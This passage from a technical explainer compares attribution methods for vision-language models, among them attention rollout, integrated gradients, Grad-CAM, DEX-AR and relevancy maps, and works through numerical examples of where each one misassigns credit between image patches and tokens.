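| Wholly on patch 4 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Mixing the positions evenly makes the map fainter but leaves the patches in the same order. If every position instead attends to patch 4, that patch ranks first once *s* exceeds 0.375, even though the decoder gave it only a tenth of the credit.

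Patch 4's top score is right if the encoder copied the patch's content into every visual token, but wrong if the positions attended to the patch and took in little of its content. The small value vectors of many attention sinks suggest that the second case can happen. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so rollout cannot distinguish them.

Multiplying the layers moves some of this credit elsewhere. Suppose the positions attend to patch 4 only in the last layer, and position 4 attends evenly to all four patches in the layer below. When rollout follows the credit back one more layer, half stays on patch 4 through the residual connection and half spreads evenly across the four patches, so *u* becomes (0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.625). This step suits high-norm background patches, which collect information from the whole image. Averaging the layers instead of multiplying them leaves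 it out.

The encoder's depth causes a more serious problem. If all positions share an attention pattern in each layer, the half-and-half rule leaves only 2⁻ᴸ of each patch's content in place after *L* layers, which is a quarter after two layers and about one part in eight million after 23. The term (1 − *s*)*d* then nearly vanishes, and the map shows *u* whatever the answer. Heads that attend to nearby patches keep real maps from becoming this uniform, but the rule still assumes that every layer replaces half of each position's content. With a shared pattern, *s* would be 0.6 after 23 layers only if the residual connection carried about 96% of the content in each layer. The deletion experiments on LLaVA-1.5, in which object information stayed close to the object, suggest that a fixed residual share of one half is often too low for its encoder.

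### Implementations

zjysteven's GitHub repository VLM-Visualizer combines LLaVA-1.5's decoder attention with its encoder attention. In *Visualizing the attention of vision-language models*, zjysteven (2024) calls it a work in progress that may not be the most rigorous implementation. In its example, the model is given a picture of code that prints the names of three fruits. When the model generates "apple", about 45% of the decoder's attention is on the image, and the combined map is brighter around that word in the picture. But zjysteven notes that some seemingly random areas are always bright.

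The term *su* in the four-patch example would produce such areas. In LLaVA-1.5, *E* depends only on the image, so it is the same for every word of the answer. But attention sinks in the decoder would also stay lit from word to word. Plotting *d* alone would separate the two causes, because spots that appear only after multiplication by *E* must come from the encoder. Subtracting one word's map from another's removes constant spots from either cause.

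In *Pulling Back the Curtain on VLM Attention*, a conversation narrated by a language model, Naqvi (2025) describes VLM-Visualizer's map as an average of 576 encoder maps, weighted by the decoder's scores. Each encoder map has only one value per patch, so it cannot reveal detail inside a patch, although the post says it does.

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) applies a similar composition to a small LLaVA-OneVision model to test how it names objects that don't fit their scene. The researchers averaged the decoder's attention over heads and layers, then combined it with the attention of one encoder layer at a time. Because the same tokens had high values in many images, they subtracted the average encoder map for the whole dataset and set negative values to zero. This removes high values that keep the same position from image to image, but it works less well for high-norm background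 patches, whose positions change with the background.

The paper's appendix describes reading each visual token's map from a column of the encoder's attention matrix. A column lists how strongly every position attended to that token, but the composition formula needs the row, which lists where the token's own content came from. Using columns instead can change which patch scores highest. With *u* wholly on patch 4, columns give (0.10, 0.34, 0.10, 0.10), where patch 2 scores highest only because the calculation follows the mixing in the wrong direction.

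It is easy to make mistakes at the projector when a model merges patches. Naqvi's notebook adapts the approach to RoboBrain 2.0, a model built on Qwen2.5-VL. The example image has 1,564 patches, which the projector merges into 391 visual tokens. The code selects 392 decoder weights, including one for the start-of-image marker, and pairs them with the first 392 rows of the encoder's matrix. It never uses the other three quarters of the rows. A matrix *P* with 391 rows and 1,564 columns would assign each token's weight to the correct four patches.

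The model settings printed in the notebook also show that this encoder restricts attention between patches more than CLIP's does. Only four of its 32 layers allow attention across the whole image, and the rest confine it to windows of eight by eight patches. In a rollout, attention could move between windows only through those four layers.

Zhang and colleagues, in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, use a product that stops short of the encoder. They take the attention from the position where the answer starts to each visual token and average it over heads, which gives the answer-to-token attention. For InstructBLIP, they multiply it by the Q-Former's attention from each visual token to the encoder's outputs. For LLaVA-1.5, they use the identity matrix instead. The result is the answer-to-image attention:

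$$A_{si}^{mk} = \hat A_{st}^{m}\,\hat A_{ti}^{k}$$

Here *m* is a decoder layer and *k* is a projector layer. The method doesn't multiply successive layers together, so InstructBLIP has 32 × 6 = 192 separate maps and LLaVA-1.5 has 32. Zhang and colleagues used a small set of held-out examples to choose one map for each model, and divided it by the map for a generic instruction to correct for attention unrelated to the question.

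In the composition formula, this is *dP* without *E*. Although the name refers to the image, the scores belong to the encoder's outputs, which are already mixed. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) also aggregates the decoder's attention over all heads and layers and places it on the encoder's patch grid.

Leaving out *E* is defensible for LLaVA-1.5 because it avoids the errors of a 23-layer rollout. But it assumes that encoder mixing is negligible, as enlarging a token-level map does.

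### What attention weights leave out

Rollout ignores the length and direction of the value vectors, and ignoring length makes it overrate attention sinks. Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1 and 40% to an ordinary token whose value vector has length 1. The sink contributes 0.06 and the ordinary token 0.40, so the sink supplies 13% of the output, but rollout would assign it 60% of what passes through attention.

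A rollout map cannot show that part of the image counted against the answer, because rollout ignores whether a token's contribution is positive or negative. Suppose two tokens each receive half the attention and have values of 2 and −1. They contribute 1 and −0.5, so the output is 0.5. The second token lowers the output, but rollout gives both tokens the same positive share.

Rollout also produces the same map for a given position whether the model's chosen word is "red" or "blue", because it doesn't use the output probabilities. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) rejected plain rollout for this reason in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*. They argue that it highlights tokens that received attention even if they didn't influence the particular prediction, so they weight attention by gradients instead.

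Multiplying attention matrices also leaves out the feed-forward layers. These can amplify or erase what attention brought in before it reaches the next layer, though they don't move content between patches.

Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged making many simplifying assumptions. They suggested adjusting the raw weights with gradients or replacing them with "effective attention", which leaves out the part of the weights that cannot affect a layer's output.

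ALTI, introduced by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), directly addresses the problem of value vectors. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, ALTI aggregates interactions between tokens across layers, as rollout does, but derives them from the attention block's computation, including the residual connection and layer normalisation (which rescales each vector). The share that stays in place can then vary between layers and positions, whereas rollout fixes it at half. ALTI's matrices could replace rollout's in both *d* and *E* without changing the composition formula.

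VTRACE, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, also uses the vectors. Let *a* be the attention a position pays to a token, *f* the token's value vector after the layer's output projection, and Δ the total update that attention makes at that position. For a single head, the token's score in that layer is

$$w = \frac{\max\left(0,\; a\,\langle \tilde f, \Delta\rangle\right)}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

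The angle brackets denote a measure of how closely the two vectors point the same way. The tilde means that VTRACE first subtracts the average vector for the token's type, image or text, to remove what all tokens of that type have in common. Without that subtraction, the two tokens with values of 2 and −1 would score 1 and 0. Because VTRACE sets negative scores to zero, the opposing token gets no credit, but the map still cannot show opposition.

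VTRACE averages these scores over layers and then adds up all routes from token to token. The averaging includes some routes that the network doesn't have, such as one where evidence enters a question token in layer 30 and leaves it in layer 2. Rollout excludes such routes because it multiplies the layers in order.

Yuan and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3-VL-8B by removing or restoring image tokens in order of their scores and tracking the probability of the model's response. A good map gives a high insertion score, because the probability recovers quickly, and a low deletion score. Rollout averaged 0.58 for insertion and 0.41 for deletion over the six benchmarks. IFR, which follows routes through the model's internal vectors, averaged 0.58 and 0.39, and VTRACE averaged 0.64 and 0.34.

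Much of VTRACE's advantage comes from following indirect routes. Without that step, its insertion score fell to 0.58, level with rollout, although its deletion score of 0.36 was still better. Using the vectors therefore seems to help identify tokens the response needs, but there is little evidence here that it helps find tokens that are enough to restore the response. All of these scores evaluate the tracing only as far as the visual tokens, so they don't show whether value-aware matrices would give a better *E*.

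## Carrying gradients from the answer to the pixels

Rollout has to guess how much content the residual connection preserves, and it ignores value vectors and feed-forward layers. A gradient takes in all of these, because the chain rule of calculus applies to every operation in the network. Let *E* again stand for the encoder together with the projector, so that *h* = *E*(*x*) are the visual tokens and *f* = *D*(*h*) is the answer's score. The gradient at the pixels is

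$$\nabla_x f = J_E^{T}\,\nabla_h D$$

where *J*, the Jacobian of *E*, lists how fast each number in the visual tokens changes with each pixel value. Its transpose turns a gradient at the visual tokens into a gradient at the pixels.

In the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the gradient at the visual tokens consists of 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The image has 338,688 colour values, so the full Jacobian would have about 800 billion entries. Backpropagation, which is also used to train these networks, avoids building this matrix by computing the product of the gradient and the Jacobian one layer at a time, working backwards.

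Gradients need no special rule to pass from the language decoder to the vision encoder. If the projector merges or resamples patches, backpropagation goes through its weights like any others. If part of the scene appears in both a tile and a smaller copy of the whole image, the two contributions add up at the original pixels. But every step has to be differentiable, and the code that cuts images into tiles often isn't. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, had to rewrite the cropping step with differentiable operations before gradients could reach the image. Researchers also need access to the model's internals, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that users can only run forward passes on many strong multimodal models.

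### Why one number per token is not enough

The chain rule is exact only if the decoder passes back a full gradient vector for each visual token. Suppose a token has two channels, *a* and *b*. Channel *a* copies patch 1 and channel *b* copies patch 2. Both patches have the value 1, and the answer's score is *f* = *a* − *b*. The gradient at the token is (1, −1). Sending it back through the encoder and multiplying by the patch values gives patch 1 a credit of +1 and patch 2 a credit of −1.

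The token's total credit is 1 − 1 = 0, so passing credit back from the token-level map gives both patches zero. But setting patch 1 to zero would lower the score from 0 to −1.

The same difficulty arises when the token's credit isn't zero. With the same encoder and patch values, three different decoders can give the token a credit of 2:

| Answer's score | Token's credit | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
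| *a* + *b* | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2*a* | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3*a* − *b* | 2 | 3 | −1 |

A fixed matrix of shares cannot turn the same token score into three different pairs of patch scores. The weighted-sum conversion worked in the earlier two-patch example because each token was a single number. With thousands of channels, it works only if all the channels that affect the answer depend on the patches in the same proportions. A composed gradient map should therefore keep the vectors all the way back to the image and only then reduce them to one number per patch.

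### Choosing the score to differentiate

The usual choices for *f* are the chosen word's logit (its raw score before the softmax) and the logarithm of its probability. They can give different maps. If "red" and "blue" are the only candidates and *p* is the probability of "red", then

$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,(\nabla z_{\text{red}} - \nabla z_{\text{blue}})$$

where *z* is a logit. A patch that raises both logits equally gets credit under the logit of "red" but none under the log-probability. The log-probability's gradient also shrinks as the model becomes confident. At *p* = 0.99, it is a hundredth of the gradient of the gap between the two logits, so its overall brightness is a poor measure of how much the model relied on the image.

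For an answer with several tokens, the gradient of the total log-probability is the sum of the gradients for each token. Including every token lets words that the model could have predicted from the sentence affect the map. Xing and colleagues therefore run the model again with a blurred image and keep only the tokens whose log-probability falls by more than a threshold. They always exclude the first token. In an answer naming Leonardo da Vinci, blurring the image barely changes the probability of most of the later fragments of the name, because the earlier ones already determine them.

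### Gradient times input

A gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to an input. Gradient times input estimates how much the input contributed by multiplying each input value by its gradient and adding up the products within a patch or token. If the network is a weighted sum, this gives the exact effect of setting the input to zero.

The total over the visual tokens need not equal the total over the pixels. By the chain rule,

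$$\sum_j x_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = (J_E\,x)\cdot\nabla_h D, \qquad \sum_i h_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i} = h\cdot\nabla_h D$$

The totals agree for every decoder only if *J*<sub>*E*</sub>*x* = *h*. This holds when the encoder's output scales in proportion to its input, so that doubling the pixel values doubles the visual tokens. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same property to show that gradient times input matches integrated gradients, which takes more computation, in suitable networks without biases.

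A bias (a constant that a layer adds) is enough to make the total credit for the tokens differ from the total for the pixels. Suppose a pixel *x* = 1 produces a token *h* = 2*x* + 1 = 3, and the output is *f* = 3*h*. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives the token a credit of 3 × 3 = 9 and the pixel a credit of 6 × 1 = 6. The difference of 3 comes from the bias, which isn't part of the image.

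Layer normalisation has a larger effect. It subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that when gradient times input passes back through this step, the total shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 survives. In most of a transformer, the residual connection carries credit around the normalisation, which limits the damage.

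CLIP's encoder, however, also normalises each patch's vector before the first attention layer, with no residual connection around that step. That vector is the sum of a linear function of the patch's pixels and a learned vector for its position. As long as ε is small compared with the variance, rescaling the sum changes almost nothing downstream, so the gradient-times-input scores of its two parts nearly cancel. In LLaVA-1.5, a patch's score is therefore roughly the negative of its position vector's score. The patch scores can still differ from one another, but they don't add up to the answer's score.

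Attention also changes the total of the gradient-times-input scores as they pass back through it, because changing a vector alters both the content it passes on and the attention weights. Ali and colleagues fix both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants during the backward pass, which turns gradient times input into a form of relevance propagation.

### Integrated gradients and the path between two images

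Gradient times input fails when the answer's score has levelled off. If *f* rises with *h* up to *h* = 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at *h* = 2 is zero, even though setting *h* to zero would remove the whole score. Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), instead averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the real input:

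$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the levelled-off example with a baseline of zero, the average gradient is 0.5, which gives the correct credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), even in models with biases and layer normalisation. This property is called completeness.

For images, the baseline is often black, so the line is a series of increasingly bright copies of the photograph. The encoder is nonlinear, so the visual tokens it produces from these copies trace a curve. Integrated gradients computed directly on the tokens instead follows a straight line, through mixtures of token vectors that may not correspond to any image.

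An example without encoder mixing shows the effect. Let each token depend only on its own patch, with *h*₁ = *x*₁ and *h*₂ = *x*₂², and let *f* = *h*₁*h*₂. Both patches have the value 1 and the baseline is 0:

| Map | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, straight path | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Tokens, straight path | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Tokens, curved path from the pixels | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

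The two straight-path maps disagree even though no information moved between positions. The pixel map divides up the score's rise as the photograph brightens, while the straight-path token map divides up the rise as the token vectors move towards their final values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, says this dependence on the path isn't necessarily an error, because attribution has no unique answer without further assumptions.

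The curved-path token map is an application of conductance, which *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defined as the share of integrated gradients that flows through a hidden unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance equals integrated gradients along the path that the hidden units trace. In practice, it takes a simple sum:

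$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\Big|_{x^{(k)}}\,\big(h(x^{(k)}) - h(x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

Here *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the *k*th image on the path from the baseline to the photograph. Summing the result over a token's channels gives a token-level map that uses the same path and has the same total as the pixel-level map. Apart from numerical error, any difference between the two maps comes from where the credit is located before and after the encoder.

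The numerical error can be large with few steps. In the two-token example, eight steps of this sum give credits of 0.40 and 0.73, which total 1.13 instead of 1. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) cites a recommendation of 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Comparing the total credit with *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) is an easy way to check whether the sum used enough steps.

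Baselines need as much care as paths, because a token vector of zeros is not what the encoder produces for a black image. In the example with *h* = 2*x* + 1 and *f* = 3*h*, a black pixel produces a token of 1, so integrated gradients gives a total of 6 from a black pixel but 9 from a zero token. To make the totals comparable, the token baseline should be the encoder's output for the baseline image. A pixel baseline of zeros can also mislead, because CLIP's preprocessing subtracts an average colour from the pixels. After this step, black has negative values and an array of zeros represents a grey image.

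*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) combined these choices. Its baseline input was a black image with padding in place of the user's text, but it applied integrated gradients at the decoder's first block, using the layer version in the Captum software library. That version draws a straight line between the activations that the baseline and the real input produce at that layer, so the path doesn't run through pixel space. The paper used eight steps, then took the absolute values of the attribution scores to compare the shares of text and image. The shares therefore reflect the size of the scores regardless of sign, and no longer divide up the change in the answer's score.

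With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero credit, because *x* − *x*′ is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem if the model has to recognise a blackbird. The visual tokens over the bird can still get credit, because the encoder mixes information between patches, which makes these tokens differ from those of a black image. Researchers have tried averaging the maps from black and white baselines, or from many training images used as baselines, so that the result doesn't depend on one colour.

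### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a chosen layer and makes a map from the vectors there. Its original version, for convolutional networks, averages each channel's gradient over all positions and uses the averages to weight the channels. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, describe a version for vision-language models that keeps the separate gradient at each position. For visual token *i* in layer *l*, the score is

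$$g_i = \sum_c \max\left(0,\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial Z^{l}_{ic}}\,Z^{l}_{ic}\right)$$

where *Z*<sub>*ic*</sub> is the value of channel *c*. This is gradient times input at an inner layer, without the negative channels. The token with credits of +1 and −1 scores 1 here instead of 0. That avoids an empty map, but it also gives a token a high score when its channels work against each other and it has no net effect.

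The chosen layer determines how much of the image's influence the map can include. At the decoder's input, all of that influence still passes through the visual tokens. In later layers, text positions have already taken in some of the image information, so the gradient at the visual tokens leaves that part out. At the output of the last decoder layer, the gradient at every visual token is exactly zero, because the model computes the next word from the last text position alone. A late-layer map can therefore be faint even when the answer depended heavily on the image.

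A gradient taken inside the encoder includes everything the decoder did with the visual tokens. Using an earlier encoder layer brings the map closer to the pixels, because there are fewer rounds of mixing between that layer and the image. However, CLIP's class token holds some of the credit there, and a map of the patches leaves it out. LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use the encoder's last layer, so a script that selects that layer gets no gradient.

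Some models have no single grid on which to plot scores for image regions. Cambrian, one of the models that Xing and colleagues studied, combines four vision encoders, and they argue that matching inner layers to image regions is unreliable in such designs. They instead put a mask over the image before it enters any encoder and use gradients to adjust the mask step by step. They look for a small region that lowers the answer's score when blurred and preserves that score when everything else is blurred. The method backpropagates through the whole model, but the final score for each part of the image is its mask value, not its gradient. Optimising the mask took an average of 7.4 seconds per sample.

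### Gradient-weighted attention

Gradients can also correct attention weights. If changing an attention weight would not change the answer's score, that weight probably doesn't deserve credit for the answer, however large it is. *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to BLIP-2, a predecessor of InstructBLIP with the same kind of projector. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

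The method starts from the same two maps as their unweighted product: the answer-to-token attention, *A*, and the Q-Former's attention, *B*. It multiplies each weight by its own gradient, sets negative gradients to zero, and then multiplies the two maps together:

$$\tilde A = A \odot \max(0, \nabla_A v), \qquad \tilde B = B \odot \max(0, \nabla_B v), \qquad \text{map} = \tilde A\,\tilde B$$

Here *v* is the log-probability of the most likely first word, and the circled dot means multiplying entry by entry.

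This product looks like the chain rule, but a model with one channel shows that it isn't. Let the answer be *v* = Σₜ *a*ₜ*h*ₜ, where *a*ₜ is the decoder's attention to token *t*, and let each token be *h*ₜ = Σⱼ *b*ₜⱼ*x*ⱼ. With the attention weights fixed, the correct credit for encoder output *j* is Σₜ *a*ₜ*b*ₜⱼ*x*ⱼ. The gradients are *h*ₜ for the decoder's weights and *a*ₜ*x*ⱼ for the Q-Former's, so the method gives

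$$\sum_t (a_t h_t)\,(b_{tj}\,a_t x_j) = \sum_t (a_t h_t)\,(a_t b_{tj} x_j)$$

The right-hand side multiplies each route's correct credit by the credit of the token it passes through. This counts the decoder's effect twice, because the gradient of a Q-Former weight already includes it. In this model, summing *b* times its gradient over the tokens would give the correct credit without the other map.

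Double counting favours evidence that passes through a few strong tokens. Suppose one token that copies output 1 has a weight of 0.4 in the answer, and three tokens that copy output 2 have weights of 0.2 each, with all values equal to 1. The correct credits are 0.4 for output 1 and 0.6 for output 2. The product gives 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which wrongly ranks output 1 above output 2.

Gradient-weighted attention is therefore a heuristic, but a reasonable one for finding a region to enlarge, which is how Zhang and colleagues use it. In LLaVA-1.5, *B* is the identity matrix, so nothing is counted twice. The map then contains only the decoder's direct attention at one layer, weighted by gradients, and still leaves out evidence that passed through the question's tokens. Yuan and colleagues mention a related method, GLIMPSE, that carries gradient-weighted attention across layers and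 so can include indirect routes.

For LLaVA-1.5, Zhang and colleagues use decoder layer 14. In their results table, averaging all layers instead changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in both models, but in the text they report a fall of about 3.5 points.

### DEX-AR

Bousselham and colleagues designed DEX-AR for models that generate answers one token at a time. For each generated token, the method works through the decoder's layers separately:

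1. It applies the logit lens at the last position, which gives an early estimate of the chosen word's logit.
2. It computes the gradient of that logit with respect to the same layer's attention weights.
3. It keeps the gradients for attention from the last position to the visual tokens, and sets negative ones to zero.
4. It weights each head by its largest gradient on a visual token minus its largest gradient on a text token, or by zero if the difference is negative.
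5. It adds up the weighted gradients over heads and layers, and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1.

If a head's largest visual gradient is 0.5 and its largest text gradient is 0.2, its weight is the difference, 0.3. If the values are 0.4 and 0.6, its weight is 0. A similar comparison across all heads and layers then determines how much each word's map contributes to the map for the whole answer. In one example, the model splits "suitcase" into "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" highlights the suitcases, while the map for "case" is practically empty because the preceding text makes that fragment easy to predict.

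Gradient-weighted attention multiplies a token's gradient by its attention weight, while DEX-AR uses the gradient without that multiplication. DEX-AR's score therefore measures the effect of giving a token more attention, which can differ from what the token contributed. Suppose that in one attention head, one token receives 1% of the attention and has a gradient of 5, while another receives 50% and has a gradient of 2. Multiplying weight by gradient gives 0.05 and 1, so the second token contributed far more. Within that head, DEX-AR ranks the first token higher because its gradient is larger.

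Leaving out the weights does help with attention sinks. The gradient with respect to an attention weight depends on the token's value vector, and most sinks have small value vectors. In examples from Bousselham and colleagues, bright background spots on the raw attention map disappear from the DEX-AR map. The method can also separate two uses of the same word. When the model writes that a grey cat is next to an orange cat, the first "cat" highlights the grey one and the second highlights the orange one, because different content is relevant at the last position each time.

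Several steps depart from the chain rule. Each layer has its own estimated logit, so the gradient excludes what later layers did to the result. Keeping only the last position also excludes evidence that passed through the question's tokens. The head weights are themselves gradients, so doubling all of a head's gradients quadruples its contribution. Bousselham and colleagues justify using every layer by the results on LLaVA-1.5, where overlap with object outlines was 36%, against 33% with the last layer alone.

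DEX-AR is also fast, at 0.71 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5 compared with 8.2 for integrated gradients. But it outputs only one number per visual token, so its attribution can't be extended back through the vision encoder with the chain rule.

### Noise in pixel gradients

The methods that go all the way to the image have to deal with noise. Zhang and colleagues' simplest map takes the length of the gradient across the three colour channels at each pixel:

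$$G = \lVert \nabla_x v \rVert_2$$

This map often lights up areas of constant colour, such as a blue sky. Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that a tiny change in a flat area can create an edge, and the model may react strongly to it. The gradient correctly measures the effect of that hypothetical change, but the sky may have contributed nothing to the answer. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a broader cause, often called shattered gradients, in which a deep network's gradient can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical inputs.

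Taking the length of the gradient makes the problem worse because it removes the signs. Suppose every pixel in a patch has the value 0.8, and the gradients alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel. The average length is 1, so the patch looks important. Gradient times input gives equal numbers of 0.8 and −0.8, which sum to zero. This correctly predicts that a small uniform change in the patch's colour would have no effect.

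Zhang and colleagues use an edge filter to suppress flat areas. In the 2025 version, a three-by-three high-pass filter picks out sharp changes in brightness or colour, and a median filter removes isolated specks. The method then sets the gradient to zero wherever the filtered image falls below its own median, and averages what remains within each patch.

The filter depends only on the image, so it removes the same areas whatever the question. If someone asks what colour the sky is, the filter can delete the region that supports the answer. It also makes a map look more convincing than the gradients justify, since even random gradients would follow the outlines of objects after filtering.

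The 2023 paper tested the edge filter by cropping to the highlighted region and asking BLIP-2 to read text in it. Accuracy was 25.9% without cropping, 26.2% with the unfiltered gradient map and 29.9% with the filtered one. Nearly all of the improvement depended on the filter. Cropping with the edge filter alone would show how much the gradient added.

Averaging the map over several slightly noisy copies of the image is a common alternative that doesn't favour edges. It reduces fluctuations that differ between copies, but each copy requires another backward pass through the language decoder and vision encoder. On LLaVA-1.5, a single pixel-gradient map took Zhang and colleagues 2.4 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.9 seconds for gradient-weighted attention.

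## Propagating relevance through both stages

Papers on vision-language models use the word "relevance" for two different calculations. A relevancy map multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and accumulates the results from layer to layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the answer's score back through the layers without changing the total. The names are similar because relevancy maps developed from a method that used LRP. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) simplified their earlier method, which multiplied LRP scores by gradients, by replacing the LRP scores with attention weights.

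### Chefer's relevancy map

For each layer, the method multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the *H* heads. It then updates a matrix *R*, working from the first layer to the last:

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max(0,\; \nabla A_h \odot A_h), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

*R* starts as the identity matrix because each token contains only its own content before the first attention layer. At the end, *R*ᵢⱼ scores how relevant token *j* is to position *i*.

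For example, an input might have two patches followed by a text token T, which produces the answer. In the lower layer, T has gradient-weighted attention of 0.2 to patch 1 and 0.1 to patch 2, and patch 2 has 0.1 to patch 1. In the upper layer, T has 0.1 to patch 1, 0.3 to patch 2 and 0.2 to itself. Patch 1 then scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.37, and patch 2 scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

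These scores are not shares of a total, as rollout's entries are, and even their order depends on the scale of the answer's score. Multiplying that score by three before differentiating triples the direct contributions but multiplies the two-step ones by nine. Patch 1 would then score 1.53 and patch 2 would score 1.38, although the model has not changed.

Chefer and colleagues wrote rules for propagating relevance through three architectures. The first puts image and text tokens in one sequence and uses only self-attention. The second has separate image and text streams that attend to each other. In the third, a decoder attends to an encoder's output through cross-attention. LLaVA-1.5 has an encoder and a decoder, but no cross-attention between them, because the visual tokens join the decoder's sequence. The self-attention rule therefore applies to each stage separately.

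We can join the stages by computing *rPR*<sub>*E*</sub>, where *r* contains the visual entries in the decoder's row for the answer, *P* links visual tokens to encoder positions, as in rollout, and *R*<sub>*E*</sub> is the encoder's relevancy matrix. This gives the same result as starting the image part of the decoder's matrix from *PR*<sub>*E*</sub> instead of the identity. This calculation also counts the decoder's effect twice, as the gradient-weighted product for InstructBLIP does.

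The amount of encoder mixing in the result depends on how the attention is scaled. Gradient-weighted attention tends to be small, so a row of *R*<sub>*E*</sub> might have 1 for the patch itself from the identity matrix and only 0.02 in total from attention. The composed map would then look almost the same as the token-level map. For cross-attention, Chefer and colleagues rescale the attention part of each row to sum to one before adding the identity back. Doing the same here would raise the attention part from 2% of the row to 50%. Neither percentage measures how much the encoder mixed the patches.

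### LVLM-Interpret and FastRM

In *LVLM-Interpret*, Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) adapted Chefer's rule for an interactive tool that explains models such as LLaVA. They write that the scores pass back through both the language model and the vision transformer, but they give no formula for joining the two. In their case study of LLaVA-1.5, they compute the scores relative to the input features of LLaMA, the language model underlying Vicuna, and use only its self-attention layers. The resulting maps are token-level, though the tool stretches them to the size of the image.

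The paper starts with the language model because LLaVA's training left the vision encoder frozen. Freezing keeps the encoder's weights fixed during training, but the encoder still mixes information between patches whenever it processes an image, so a pixel-level map has to account for that mixing.

Leaving out the encoder is a particular drawback for this case study because its images come from MMVP, a benchmark of "CLIP-blind" images, which are difficult for models that rely on CLIP. In one example, LLaVA contradicted itself about whether a garbage truck's door was open when the question was reworded, and the text tokens had higher relevancy than the image tokens. That suggests the decoder relied on the wording, but it doesn't show whether the encoder had failed to represent the door clearly.

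In *Any plan for open-source "LVLM-Intrepret"?*, bluebluebluedd asked about the code, and the developers eventually replied with a link to a public repository. A map that includes the encoder requires attention matrices and gradients from CLIP's layers as well as LLaMA's. Users can therefore tell whether their version's map includes the encoder by checking whether the code records matrices and gradients from both models.

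Relevancy maps are slow to compute for long answers because each generated word needs its own backward pass. In *FastRM*, Ben-Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to predict the maps from the decoder's last hidden vectors. For each of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, the network predicts whether the relevancy score is at least 30% of the highest score in the map. FastRM took 0.35 seconds for 100 output tokens, compared with about 14 minutes for the original calculation. Its map is also token-level, and because it was trained on Chefer's maps, it can reproduce their errors.

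### GLIMPSE

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, found that Chefer's rule accumulated noise in the deep decoder of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model. GLIMPSE adds weights for heads, layers and words, and makes one map for a whole answer:

1. For each generated word, it multiplies the decoder's attention weights by their gradients and sets negative products to zero.
2. It gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive, adds the heads together, and rescales each row to sum to one. The result for layer *l* is a matrix *E*<sub>*l*</sub>.
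3. It gives each layer a weight *α*<sub>*l*</sub>, based on the size of its gradients and a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The layer weights sum to one.
4. It accumulates relevance from the first layer to the last, which gives a map for the word.
5. It averages the words' maps, weighting each word by its probability and by the average relevance of the prompt tokens to it.

At Shen's preferred setting, the depth factor increases by 22% per layer, so the top 20 of the decoder's 64 layers account for 98% of its total. A layer halfway up would need gradients about 600 times as large as the last layer's to get the same weight. This weighting could hide evidence that moves from the image to the question in the middle layers and reaches the answer later. But when Shen removed the factor, the maps no longer matched human attention, so the plain rule isn't a good alternative.

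The printed formula for step 4 also favours direct attention:

$$R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_l E_l)R = 2\left(I + \tfrac12\alpha_l E_l\right)R$$

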